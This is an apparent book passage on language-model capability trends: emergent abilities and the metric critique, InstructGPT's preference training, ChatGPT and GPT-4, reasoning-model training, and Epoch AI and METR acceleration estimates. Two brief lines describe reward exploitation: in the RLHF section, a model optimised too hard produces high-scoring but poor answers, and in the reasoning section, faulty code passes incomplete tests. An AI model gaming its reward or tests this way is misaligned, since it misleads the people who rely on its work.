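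The model size at which an ability appears also varies. The 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM, a later Google model, did better than chance on 14 tasks where the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 was close to guessing. Better training data may be part of the reason. DeepMind's Chinchilla passed the threshold on MMLU with 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as the company's earlier Gopher, because DeepMind trained it on more text with a similar amount of computation.

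The question of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences shows how hard these forecasts were. When GPT-3 failed at it, Brown and colleagues suggested that the cause might be the model's design, since it reads only from left to right. They proposed training a similarly large model that could use the text on both sides. PaLM also reads from left to right, but its 540-billion-parameter version, trained with about eight times GPT-3's computation, did clearly better than chance. Brown and colleagues had built what was then the largest language model in the world and had plotted its scaling curves, but they did not know that more scale would be enough.

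### How a metric can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that many of these jumps came from the scoring. The paper won an award at NeurIPS, one of the main conferences on machine learning. Its central argument needs only one formula. If a model gets each token right with probability p, an answer of L tokens is completely right with probability

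success = p^L

provided that mistakes are independent. For an answer of ten tokens, the numbers are:

| Accuracy per token | All ten right | Average number wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

Suppose five successive models have these accuracies. The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but a researcher who gives credit only for perfect answers sees scores near zero at first and then a steep rise. If the test has only a hundred questions, the first model will probably score zero, and the researcher will conclude that it completely lacks the ability.

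Multiple-choice questions can hide progress too. On a question with two options, a model goes from no marks to full marks when the probability it assigns to the right answer rises from 0.45 to 0.55. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared difference between 1 and that probability, improves only from 0.30 to 0.20.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four sizes of GPT-3, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted how many tokens the models got wrong instead of how many answers were perfect, the apparent jumps became smooth improvements. When they kept the strict scoring but asked many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that had supplied many of the reported cases. They report that over 92 per cent of its emergent abilities appeared under two metrics,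 multiple-choice grading and exact match with the right answer. They also made abilities look emergent in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported emergence, by choosing a harsh enough metric.

This is strong evidence that scoring creates many of the jumps, but the formula is too simple to explain all of GPT-3's arithmetic results. If every digit were equally likely to be right, 80 per cent on three-digit sums would imply about 93 per cent per digit, and therefore about 75 per cent on four-digit sums, but GPT-3 got 26 per cent. Longer sums evidently made each digit harder to get right, as well as adding another digit. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false and use it only as an approximation.

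Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the criticism. They warned that exact-match scoring could disguise gradual improvement, and on six BIG-Bench tasks they found that loss was already falling in small models whose scores were flat. However, they considered this an incomplete explanation, because the smooth loss did not let them predict the scale at which scores would start to rise. Their examples also included classification tasks, which do not require a model to get a long answer right token by token. The multiple-choice argument partly answers this, but only if many questions switch from wrong to right at about the same scale. Otherwise the average over the whole test would still rise gradually.

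Wei has since made a more practical argument, according to Quanta Magazine, that only the right answer matters for abilities such as arithmetic. Sanmi Koyejo, the critique's senior author, takes the opposing view that 376 is a much better answer to 100 plus 278 than −9.34 is. Koyejo is right when the aim is to study how a network learns. But somebody adding up invoices can't use either answer, and a computer program with one wrong symbol may not run. For such tasks, the steep column of the table describes what a user gets, even though the underlying cause is gradual. Schaeffer and colleagues don't deny that large models can do things that small ones cannot.

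### Thresholds of loss

Later researchers looked for jumps that a change of metric would not remove. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by their pretraining loss instead of their size. Models with the same loss did equally well on a range of tasks, even when one was smaller and had trained on more text. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain level and then improved, even under continuous metrics. The models had the same training text and basic design, so the thresholds may not apply to other developers' models.

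*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) reaches a more gradualist conclusion. A steep but smooth curve is easily mistaken for a jump when a chart has only five models spread over several orders of magnitude. With many more models, the paper shows smooth S-shaped curves on four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. Results from models that scored only slightly better than chance were often enough to forecast where performance would rise sharply.

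Two studies from 2025 found abrupt changes in very small models. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes networks that learned to add and differed only in their random starting numbers. When tested on sums of new lengths, they fell into two clusters, one good and one bad, with few in between. The clusters remained under a continuous metric, the worst loss on any token of the answer. If large models are like this, a smooth average could hide the fact that each training run either acquires an ability or doesn't, and a developer who can afford only one run must accept whichever result it gets. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including the length of the words a model produced, changed suddenly at the same point. Nobody has repeated either experiment at the scale of GPT-3, so they show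 that real jumps are possible in small networks but not that Wei's examples were real jumps.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses an explanation similar to nost's. Lu and colleagues attribute the supposed emergent abilities to a combination of learning from examples in the prompt, memory and knowledge of language. On this account, large models improve at many tasks at once because they have become better at using prompts. The long list of emergent abilities would then look more like one ability that Wei and colleagues measured many times.

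### What nobody could predict

The disagreement about smoothness has narrowed. Hardly anyone disputes that loss falls smoothly or that strict scoring exaggerates jumps, though *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. Forecasting an ability that no existing model has is harder. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, objected that Schaeffer and colleagues explain why a score jumped but do not predict which scores will jump or when, so in that sense the abilities are still unpredictable. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), likewise finds them difficult to predict by extrapolating from smaller models.

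Scaling laws are of limited help in predicting when an ability will appear. Take the invented exponent of 0.05 used earlier, and suppose that today's best model has a loss of 1.00 above the floor. If an ability appears when that gap falls to 0.80, developers will need about 87 times as much computation to reach it. If it appears at 0.75, they will need about 315 times as much. A small error in estimating the threshold therefore puts the forecast off by several years or many billions of dollars. Du and colleagues could find their thresholds only because some models had already crossed them.

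The best forecasts so far need a model that has begun to show the ability, if only slightly. They help judge how soon a weak skill will become reliable. They would not have helped anyone in 2018 predict whether a language model would learn to do new tasks from a prompt, and they didn't help Brown and colleagues with the question about word meanings, where GPT-3 was still at chance. OpenAI later predicted GPT-4's loss accurately before training finished, but predicting the loss doesn't answer most of what people want to know about a new model.

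## ChatGPT and GPT-4, 2022 to 2024

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free website where anyone could converse with a tuned version of GPT-3.5, a successor to GPT-3. It was OpenAI's first hit with the public and brought a jump in the number of people using a language model, although the model behind it had changed fairly little. GPT-4, which followed on 14 March 2023, was a jump in capability.

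### Learning from people's preferences

GPT-3 was awkward to use because OpenAI had trained it only to continue text. A user who typed "Write a short poem about frogs" might get back "Write a short poem about toads", since lists of such requests are common on the web. To get an answer, users had to rephrase their request as the beginning of a text that the answer would naturally continue.

One remedy is instruction tuning, in which researchers fine-tune a model on many tasks, each with a written instruction. For example, they might add "Is this review positive or negative?" to film reviews that people have already labelled, and train the model to produce the label. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) say that studies consistently found that this also improved performance on tasks not used in the training. But the training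 tasks came from academic benchmarks, and OpenAI's customers mostly wanted help with other tasks. About 46 per cent of their prompts asked for open-ended writing, and only 3.5 per cent asked for classification.

Ouyang and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, therefore trained GPT-3 on customers' own prompts, with the help of 40 contractors. They called the result InstructGPT and trained it in three steps:

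1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. This used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. The researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict these rankings.
3. The tuned model answered another 31,000 prompts. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the tuned model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

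The reward model gives each answer a number r, and training fits those numbers to the contractors' choices with the same S-shaped function σ that the ECI uses:

probability that a person prefers A to B = σ( r(A) − r(B) )

If A has a reward of 2 and B has a reward of 1, the formula predicts that people will choose A 73 per cent of the time. The method works without a definition of a good story because people only have to judge which of two stories is better, which is much easier than writing one. But the reward model only approximates what people like, and a language model trained too hard to maximise its scores can produce answers that score well but read badly. The researchers therefore penalised InstructGPT for straying far from the model produced in the first step.

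The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included a few solved examples. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which was about 135 times as large. The largest language models had grown 170-fold in the 20 months before GPT-3, so on this measure the tuning matched at least 19 months of growth in size.

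The small model was better than GPT-3 at doing what people asked, though it did not contain more knowledge. Tuning lowered scores on some reading comprehension and translation benchmarks until the researchers mixed some ordinary pretraining text back in. It also improved accuracy. In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only what is in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

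Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had, which suggests that the result did not simply reflect the tastes of the contractors who trained it. Training on customers' prompts also mattered. InstructGPT beat the model from the first step in 73 per cent of comparisons, while versions of GPT-3 tuned on two academic collections, FLAN and T0, beat that same model in only 30 and 27 per cent.

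### ChatGPT's users

OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to be a sensation. Heaven's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* reports that people at the company saw it as a "research preview" of two-year-old technology and released it partly to collect feedback on its flaws. Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* reports that some employees thought the public might find it boring. They had some reason to, since a chatbot Meta had released a few months earlier had flopped.

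MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) cites estimates that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in January 2023, two months after launch. Khaleej Times gives a figure of a little over 30 million, from two people who had seen the numbers. Instagram took nearly a year to reach 10 million users, so ChatGPT gained users about 18 times as fast even on the lower estimate, and 60 times as fast on the higher one.

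Much of this came from removing obstacles. GPT-3's users had at first joined a waiting list, then paid for access and learned to write prompts. ChatGPT was free and responded to ordinary requests. Rivals at larger companies complained that the underlying technology was not new, and they were mostly right, but ChatGPT reached people who had never heard of GPT-3.

A jump in users can still affect later progress in the models by attracting investment. Within weeks Microsoft had agreed a $10 billion deal with OpenAI and begun building the technology into Office and its search engine, Bing.

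### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives neither the model's size nor the computation used to train it, but it does describe two forecasts. For one, the researchers fitted a scaling law to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without looking at any partial results, they used the law to predict the model's final loss on a collection of the company's own code, which they had kept out of the training data. The prediction was very accurate.

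The second forecast concerned HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and was closer to something a user would care about. The researchers registered it before training finished, using only information from before training began. They assumed that the average logarithm of the pass rate, meaning the share of attempts that solve a problem, follows a power law:

−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

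C is again the computation used in training. Suppose all the problems are equally hard and each tenfold increase in computation halves the left-hand side. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Computation, relative to the full model | −log(pass rate) | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100,000 | 9.6 | 0.007% |
| 1/10,000 | 4.8 | 0.8% |
| 1/1,000 | 2.4 | 9% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 74% |

The logarithm of the pass rate halves from each row to the next, so a forecaster could predict the last row by halving the third row's logarithm three more times, even though the first three pass rates might make the models look hopeless at programming. The first row is hard to measure because the model solves a problem only about once in 15,000 attempts. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the comparison could solve at least once in a large number of attempts.

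The researchers left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Their forecasts were good for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than they expected on the easiest one. Predicting performance on these problems is more impressive than predicting loss.

OpenAI also says that some abilities remained hard to predict. A contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize had collected tasks on which larger models did worse. In one of them, Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge from the odds whether someone was right to take a bet, when the outcome went against those odds. GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from earlier models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

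Scores on multiple-choice tests are also hard to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes this to the probability that models assign to the wrong options. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 30 to 40 per cent. If the most plausible wrong answer stays at 35 per cent, the model now gets the question right. But if the larger model has also learned to rule out the implausible options, that wrong answer may rise to 45 per cent, and the model still gets the question wrong. A forecaster therefore has to predict both probabilities for every question.

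### The exams

OpenAI gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 a long list of exams written for people. These are some of the results, with OpenAI's estimates of the percentile among human candidates:

| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (US lawyers) | 213 of 400 (10th) | 298 of 400 (90th) |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 149 (40th) | 163 (88th) |
| US biology olympiad, semifinal | 43 of 150 (31st to 33rd) | 87 of 150 (99th to 100th) |
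| AP Calculus BC (advanced school mathematics) | 1 of 5 (0 to 7th) | 4 of 5 (43rd to 59th) |
| GRE writing (graduate admission) | 4 of 6 (54th) | 4 of 6 (54th) |
| AP English Literature | 2 of 5 (8th to 22nd) | 2 of 5 (8th to 22nd) |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | 260 (below 5th) | 392 (below 5th) |

The improvement was very uneven. GPT-4 was still poor at hard programming problems and no better than before at school essays on literature. Some exam questions had appeared in its training data, so OpenAI also scored each exam without them and reported the lower of the two scores.

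The bar exam got most of the attention, and it gives the most flattering picture. OpenAI's 90th percentile came from a comparison with people who sat the Illinois exam in February. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4’s bar exam performance*, points out that many of them were repeating the exam after failing it in July, and that they score much lower than candidates in general. Other comparison groups give quite different percentiles:

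| Compared with | Whole exam | Written parts |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates (OpenAI) | 90th | n/a |
| July candidates | 69th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 42nd |
| Qualified lawyers | 45th | 15th |

The last row comes from a 2023 version of Martínez's paper, as summarised in *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025). The researchers who first tested GPT-4 on the bar exam reject Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, but Martínez's choice of groups is more sensible if the question is how GPT-4 compares with lawyers. GPT-4 still improved on GPT-3.5. Tech Brew (2024) notes that GPT-4's score of 297 in an earlier test is enough to pass in every US jurisdiction that uses the exam, while GPT-3.5 was far below the pass mark.

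Percentiles also make the jump look bigger than the marks do. GPT-4 gained 85 marks out of 400, but because so many candidates score in the middle, that moved it past 80 per cent of the February group.

OpenAI found that GPT-4 did about as well on multiple-choice exams before its tuning with human feedback as after it, so the exam results came mostly from pretraining. But when people compared answers to 5,214 prompts from users of ChatGPT and OpenAI's other customers, they preferred GPT-4's to GPT-3.5's only 70 per cent of the time. In an earlier test, people had preferred InstructGPT's answers to plain GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time. The two tests used different prompts, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that tuning had improved answers to everyday requests at least as much as the step up to GPT-4 did.

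Judging by the ECI, GPT-4 was roughly 16 months ahead of the trend. In Epoch AI's table, it scored 126 and a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 scored 113. The best models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024, so 13 points is about 20 months of progress, but GPT-4 came out only three and a half months after ChatGPT. The estimate could easily be off by half a year, since OpenAI's June 2023 update of GPT-4 scored only 122, and the 8 points a year partly reflect GPT-4 itself. Even so, the evidence that GPT-4 was well ahead of its time is stronger than the evidence for GPT-3.

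### What happened to the researchers

In May and June 2022, half a year before ChatGPT's release, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 327 people who had recently published in the field. Only 17 per cent agreed that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve any important practical problem in NLP, given the data and computing power that might exist this century. Respondents guessed that 47 per cent of their colleagues would agree, the largest such error in the survey. Seventy-two per cent thought the field focused too much on scale, and half thought that explicit representations of linguistic structure would be necessary for some important problems. Thirty per cent expected an "NLP winter" within ten years, with funding and jobs falling by at least half.

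The claim about scale was so strong that a researcher could reject it and still expect the next model to be much better. The sample was also only about 5 per cent of those eligible, and it included too many Americans and probably too many Twitter users. But the survey does show that most respondents were not basing their careers on larger models when ChatGPT appeared.

Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former NLP researchers about the period. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI recalled that many of the problems people were working on disappeared in a day. At a large NLP conference the week after ChatGPT's launch, somebody asked whether the conference would be the last. Tom McCoy of Yale, who had helped build the HANS test, said that a rival often makes one project pointless, but ChatGPT made whole types of research pointless. Christopher Potts of Stanford used to work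 a lot on classifying sentences as positive or negative, and says that such questions have become peripheral.

Doctoral students suffered most, since some had already begun dissertations on problems that a prompt could now solve. Some formed support groups. Liam Dugan, then a student at the University of Pennsylvania, knew nobody who left, but he saw people become cynical and put off their work. At the AI company Hugging Face, Nazneen Rajani's manager told her that the company had dismissed part of the research team and that the rest would have to build or tune large models.

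Some researchers had been shocked earlier. Chris Callison-Burch, also at Pennsylvania, got early access to GPT-3 and tried it on the topics of his recent students' dissertations. He thought he could reproduce five years of a student's work in about a month, and after that ChatGPT surprised him less. Julian Michael, who led the 2022 survey, remembered researchers abandoning many projects when BERT came out in 2018. With three such upheavals in just over four years, the field was probably changing quickly throughout the period rather than making a single jump.

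Others saw more continuity. Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen pointed out that since the word vectors of 2013, the idea had been to learn something from a large amount of text and use it elsewhere. She was not upset, because she did not think anyone had solved language. Although McCoy had talked about lost research, he added that people had spent the 2010s putting together data sets and applying neural networks to them, and that they still did so with larger data sets and networks.

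These accounts are compatible, because Rogers was talking about the underlying method and Beltagy about which problems were still worth a researcher's time. A method can improve gradually until it does a task well enough, and then everyone working on that task has to find another problem within a few weeks. The interviews are good evidence of how that felt, but weak evidence about the rate of technical progress.

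### The year nobody beat GPT-4

GPT-4 had the highest ECI score for roughly a year, and no model since has led for a third as long. Claude 3 Opus overtook it at the end of February 2024 by 0.3 points, far less than the uncertainty in either score. Between then and July 2026, the lead changed 17 times and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Leads also become shorter when more companies compete, so shorter leads alone do not show that progress is faster.

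GPT-4 seems to have arrived early, and other developers needed a year to match it. Its jump was not a level shift, because the record stayed flat that year while the old trend line kept rising, and by the time of Claude 3 Opus the lead over the trend had shrunk from 16 months to about five.

Progress then picked up again. Even excluding reasoning models, the best score rose from 126.5 in February 2024 to 134.3 in October. Yet the idea that progress had plateaued became popular that autumn. In November The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had since left, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. In December he argued at NeurIPS that computing power would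 keep growing but the supply of text would not, because there is only one internet.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that "there is no wall", but there were better replies. Scaling laws had always implied that each improvement would require more computation than the last. The comparison with GPT-3 was also unfair, because outside estimates put GPT-4's training computation at about 70 times GPT-3's, and nobody had yet made another increase of that size. With the exponent of 0.05 used earlier, increasing computation 70 times removes 19 per cent of the loss above the floor, while increasing it ten times removes 11 per cent.

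The old tests also left little room for improvement. On MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, GPT-3.5 had scored 70.0 per cent and GPT-4 86.4 per cent. Even a perfect score would have added only 13.6 points, so no later model could match GPT-4's 16.4-point gain. Finally, developers could use computation for something other than pretraining, as OpenAI had begun to do in September 2024 with the first version of its reasoning model o1.

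OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had since left, estimated that it used roughly ten times as much pretraining computation as GPT-4. Ho and colleagues' estimates imply that such an increase should add 6 to 10 points to the ECI, and GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, about 11 points more than GPT-4. This was a little disappointing, because two years of better methods should have added something too, but pretraining still worked. GPT-4.5 seemed more disappointing than it was mainly because o1 had already scored 142.7.

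The argument that progress had plateaued was therefore partly right about pretraining but wrong about the field as a whole. Epoch AI finds that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training.

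## Reasoning models and GPT-5, 2024 to 2025

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. Researchers had known since 2022 that a language model does better at arithmetic and logic if the prompt asks it to work step by step. With o1, OpenAI instead trained a model specifically to do this well.

### How developers train a reasoning model

OpenAI published few details of its method, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it had trained a similar model, R1. One round of the training goes roughly like this:

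1. The model receives a problem with a definite answer, such as a question from a mathematics competition, and writes several attempts, each with its own working.
2. A program marks the final answers. In mathematics it compares them with the known answer, and in programming it runs the code on a set of tests. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model to make the text of the better attempts more likely and the text of the worse ones less likely.

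DeepSeek's algorithm decides how much to change by comparing each attempt with the others on the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore need a large supply of problems that the model solves only some of the time.

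When a program marks the answers, nobody has to write model solutions or judge the working. DeepSeek trained one version of its model without showing it any worked examples, and its score on a US mathematics competition for school students rose from about 16 to 71 per cent. During training, its working became longer and it began to go back and check earlier steps. A marking program is also harder to exploit than the reward model used to train ChatGPT, which only approximated what people like. However, incorrect code can still pass an incomplete set of tests.

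### Why more working helps

A Transformer does roughly the same amount of calculation for each token it produces. A model that must answer immediately has to solve the whole problem with that fixed amount, while a model that first writes 5,000 tokens of working can use hundreds of times as much. It can also store intermediate results in the text. To multiply 47 by 36, for example, it can write that 47 × 30 is 1,410 and 47 × 6 is 282, and then only has to add them.

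Long reasoning would help little if the model could not correct its mistakes, because each step adds another chance of one. For example, a hypothetical model that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time will complete a 50-step solution correctly only 36 per cent of the time. If it catches and corrects three-quarters of its mistakes, its effective accuracy per step rises to 99.5 per cent, and its chance of finishing correctly rises to 78 per cent. Learning to check steps can therefore matter more than getting slightly better at each one. Long reasoning helps much less when the model lacks a fact, such as the date of an obscure treaty.

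DeepSeek's models allow a fairly clean measurement of the benefit of reasoning training, because the company built R1 on the same pretrained network as V3, which it had released 25 days earlier. V3 scores 133.1 on Epoch AI's ECI and R1 scores 139.7. That gain of 6.6 points equals about a year of progress at the rate of models without reasoning training. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training took less than a fifth of the computation DeepSeek had used for pretraining. The improvement on METR's software tasks was much smaller. The time horizon rose from 18 minutes to 27, which equals less than four months of progress at the long-run rate.

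*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures what models can do without written reasoning, usually called chain of thought (CoT). It finds that, across 43 benchmarks, GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, gets about half the answers right on questions that take people three minutes. This task length, called the time horizon, has doubled about once a year since 2019. By April 2026, METR was reporting horizons of many hours for the best models, and a much faster doubling. Written reasoning probably explains much of the difference, but not all of it, because METR's tasks are different and let models use tools over many steps.

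### How far ahead of the trend o1 was

When o1-preview came out, the best model on the ECI was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in June 2024. It scored 130.0, and o1-preview scored 135.8. At the earlier rate of about 8 points a year, a gain of 5.8 points would have taken almost nine months. It took less than three, so o1-preview was about six months ahead of the trend. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for the o1-preview score runs from 132 to 139, so the true lead could be anything from a couple of weeks to 11 months.

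GPT-4's lead had been larger, at roughly 16 months. But nobody beat GPT-4 for a year, whereas OpenAI released the full version of o1 in December 2024 and raised the record to 142.7. In the six months since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the record had risen as much as it would have in 19 months at the old rate. It was now 13 months ahead of the earlier trend, and the lead was growing.

### Epoch AI's test for a change of pace

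A few fast months do not establish a lasting change. In April 2026 Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for one on four measures of capability:

- The ECI.
- METR's 50 per cent time horizon, on a logarithmic scale, so that steady doubling appears as a straight line.
- An index of mathematical ability, which the researchers built from several sets of competition and research-level problems with the same kind of S-shaped curve that the ECI uses.
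- An index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write programs to solve unusual machine learning problems.

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas below, y is the score, t is the time since the first observation, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies about the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant |
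| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Can jump and change when reasoning models arrive |
| Piecewise line | One line, or a line with one break | Can change once, at a date the data determine |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises as a power of time |
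| Exponential | a + b × e^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b / (t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at a finite date |

A curve with more adjustable numbers can usually fit past data more closely, even if it is useless for prediction. The researchers therefore used expanding-window validation to compare how well the curves forecast scores not used to fit them. For the ECI, they first fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and checked its predictions for the later ones. They then added the later models one at a time, each time refitting the curves and checking their predictions for the models that remained.

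The researchers scored the forecasts by root mean square error, which squares the errors, averages them and takes the square root. Errors of 1, 2 and 4 points give 2.6, compared with an ordinary average of 2.3, because squaring gives larger errors more weight. The main comparison used predictions up to six months ahead. The researchers had chosen that period in advance, as a compromise between looking far enough ahead to make a real forecast and working with the short history available.

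They also prepared the data in four ways. One version included only models that set a record, and another included the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two gave a value for every day, either by holding the last record until the next one or by drawing a line between them. Drawing a line keeps a burst of releases from looking like faster progress. The broad conclusions held in all four versions. The researchers also removed small parts of the data to see whether a different curve would fit best.

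Three of the four measures, all except WeirdML, showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best-fitting curve across those three was the reasoning split, in which reasoning models started above the line for other models and then improved two to three times as fast. In the terms used for the invented translation test, this was both a level shift and a slope change.

Several of the other rising curves also forecast individual measures well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise rate. It is therefore unclear whether progress moved to a higher speed and stayed there, as two straight lines imply, or is still getting faster, as an exponential or a hyperbola implies. The reasoning split also benefited somewhat from hindsight, because the researchers already knew that reasoning models had arrived and which models to put in each group. The three measures overlap too, since the ECI includes mathematics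 benchmarks.

The result also does not show that reinforcement learning alone was responsible, because developers began letting models use more computation for each answer during the same few months. Epoch AI uses "reasoning models" as a convenient label for several changes that came at nearly the same time.

### Why WeirdML did not speed up

A single straight line gave the best forecasts on WeirdML. Epoch AI suggests this may be because the benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions developers had not been training for. The benchmark also covers only about a year before reasoning models, so a real change of pace would be hard to detect.

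If the first explanation is right, it limits what the other three results show. Those results mostly concern mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Automatic checking makes these subjects convenient for benchmarks and also the easiest for reinforcement learning, and laboratories have deliberately tried to improve at them. The benchmarks may therefore be concentrated where the new training works best.

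This limitation is particularly serious for a claim about language technology in general. No program can reliably mark a persuasive letter or a translated poem the way it can mark an equation. Epoch AI says progress on such tasks may not have sped up as much, and its test does not measure that progress. The evidence for faster progress is good in mathematics and code but much weaker in translation, summarising or conversation.

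### The earlier estimate and the date of the change

Epoch AI had made a simpler estimate with data up to December 2025. It fitted two connected lines to the scores of the 17 models that had set an ECI record since late 2021. In the best fit, the lines met at 8 April 2024, when progress rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90 per cent intervals were 6 to 11 points for the earlier rate and 13 to 18 for the later one, and the speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1 times.

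Reasoning models could still be the cause of the bend, even though the first ones came out in September 2024, after the whole interval for its date, March 2023 to August 2024. The method required the two lines to meet. If the record jumps upwards and then also rises faster, connected lines can fit it only if the faster line starts before the jump.

Epoch AI later fitted separate lines to reasoning models and other models, using data to September 2026, and these can be used to check the size of this effect. On the day o1-preview came out, the line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the line for the others was at 132.6. The difference of 4.7 points is a jump equal to about nine months of progress at the slower rate. Extended backwards, the lines cross in February 2024, so a method that forces them to meet would put the bend in early 2024 even if nothing had happened until September. The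 April date is therefore compatible with reasoning models having caused the change.

### METR's doubling times

METR's time horizons also rose faster from 2024, but the estimated rate depends heavily on the tasks and years included. In January 2026, METR released a revised measure, Time Horizon 1.1, which added more long tasks and removed some faulty ones (METR, 2026).

| Tasks | Models released | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
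|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| Original | Since 2024 | 109 days | 10 times |
| Revised | Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| Revised | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

Changing the tasks alone shortened METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2024 from 109 to 89 days, which made progress look 22 per cent faster. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties and so reflect a slightly different trend. It considers the new set better overall, but the revision shows that the doubling time is uncertain by at least a few weeks.

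The starting year matters even more. In the figures that Epoch AI collected from METR's original tasks, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes in March 2023. A year later, Claude 3 Opus and an updated GPT-4 had reached only 6.4 and 6.6 minutes. A trend that begins in 2024 leaves out most of that slow year and starts just before the horizon began to climb quickly, so it is bound to be steeper. Epoch AI estimates from METR's data that progress accelerated by 40 per cent in October 2024, much less than the fall in doubling time from 207 days to 89 suggests.

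METR later corrected an error in its statistical model. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, this reduced the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) from about 14.5 hours to 12. The difference is less than a month of progress at the 89-day rate, but it means the January estimate was probably a little too fast. On the whole, METR's data support an acceleration during 2024, as the ECI does, but 89 days is close to the fastest rate one could get from them.

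### Why GPT-5 seemed incremental

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, almost two and a half years after GPT-4. Many people had expected it in 2024. They had also expected another leap like GPT-4, and many were disappointed. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), an article in the news outlet Puck, described a slowdown from giant leaps to incremental gains as a defining feature of the industry.

Plenty of evidence supported calling the model incremental. Wildeford noted in *GPT-5* that it was about level with the best Google and xAI models on a set of difficult science questions and did not beat xAI's Grok 4 on two collections of abstract puzzles. Its improvement over earlier models in advanced mathematics was only about as large as the trend implied.

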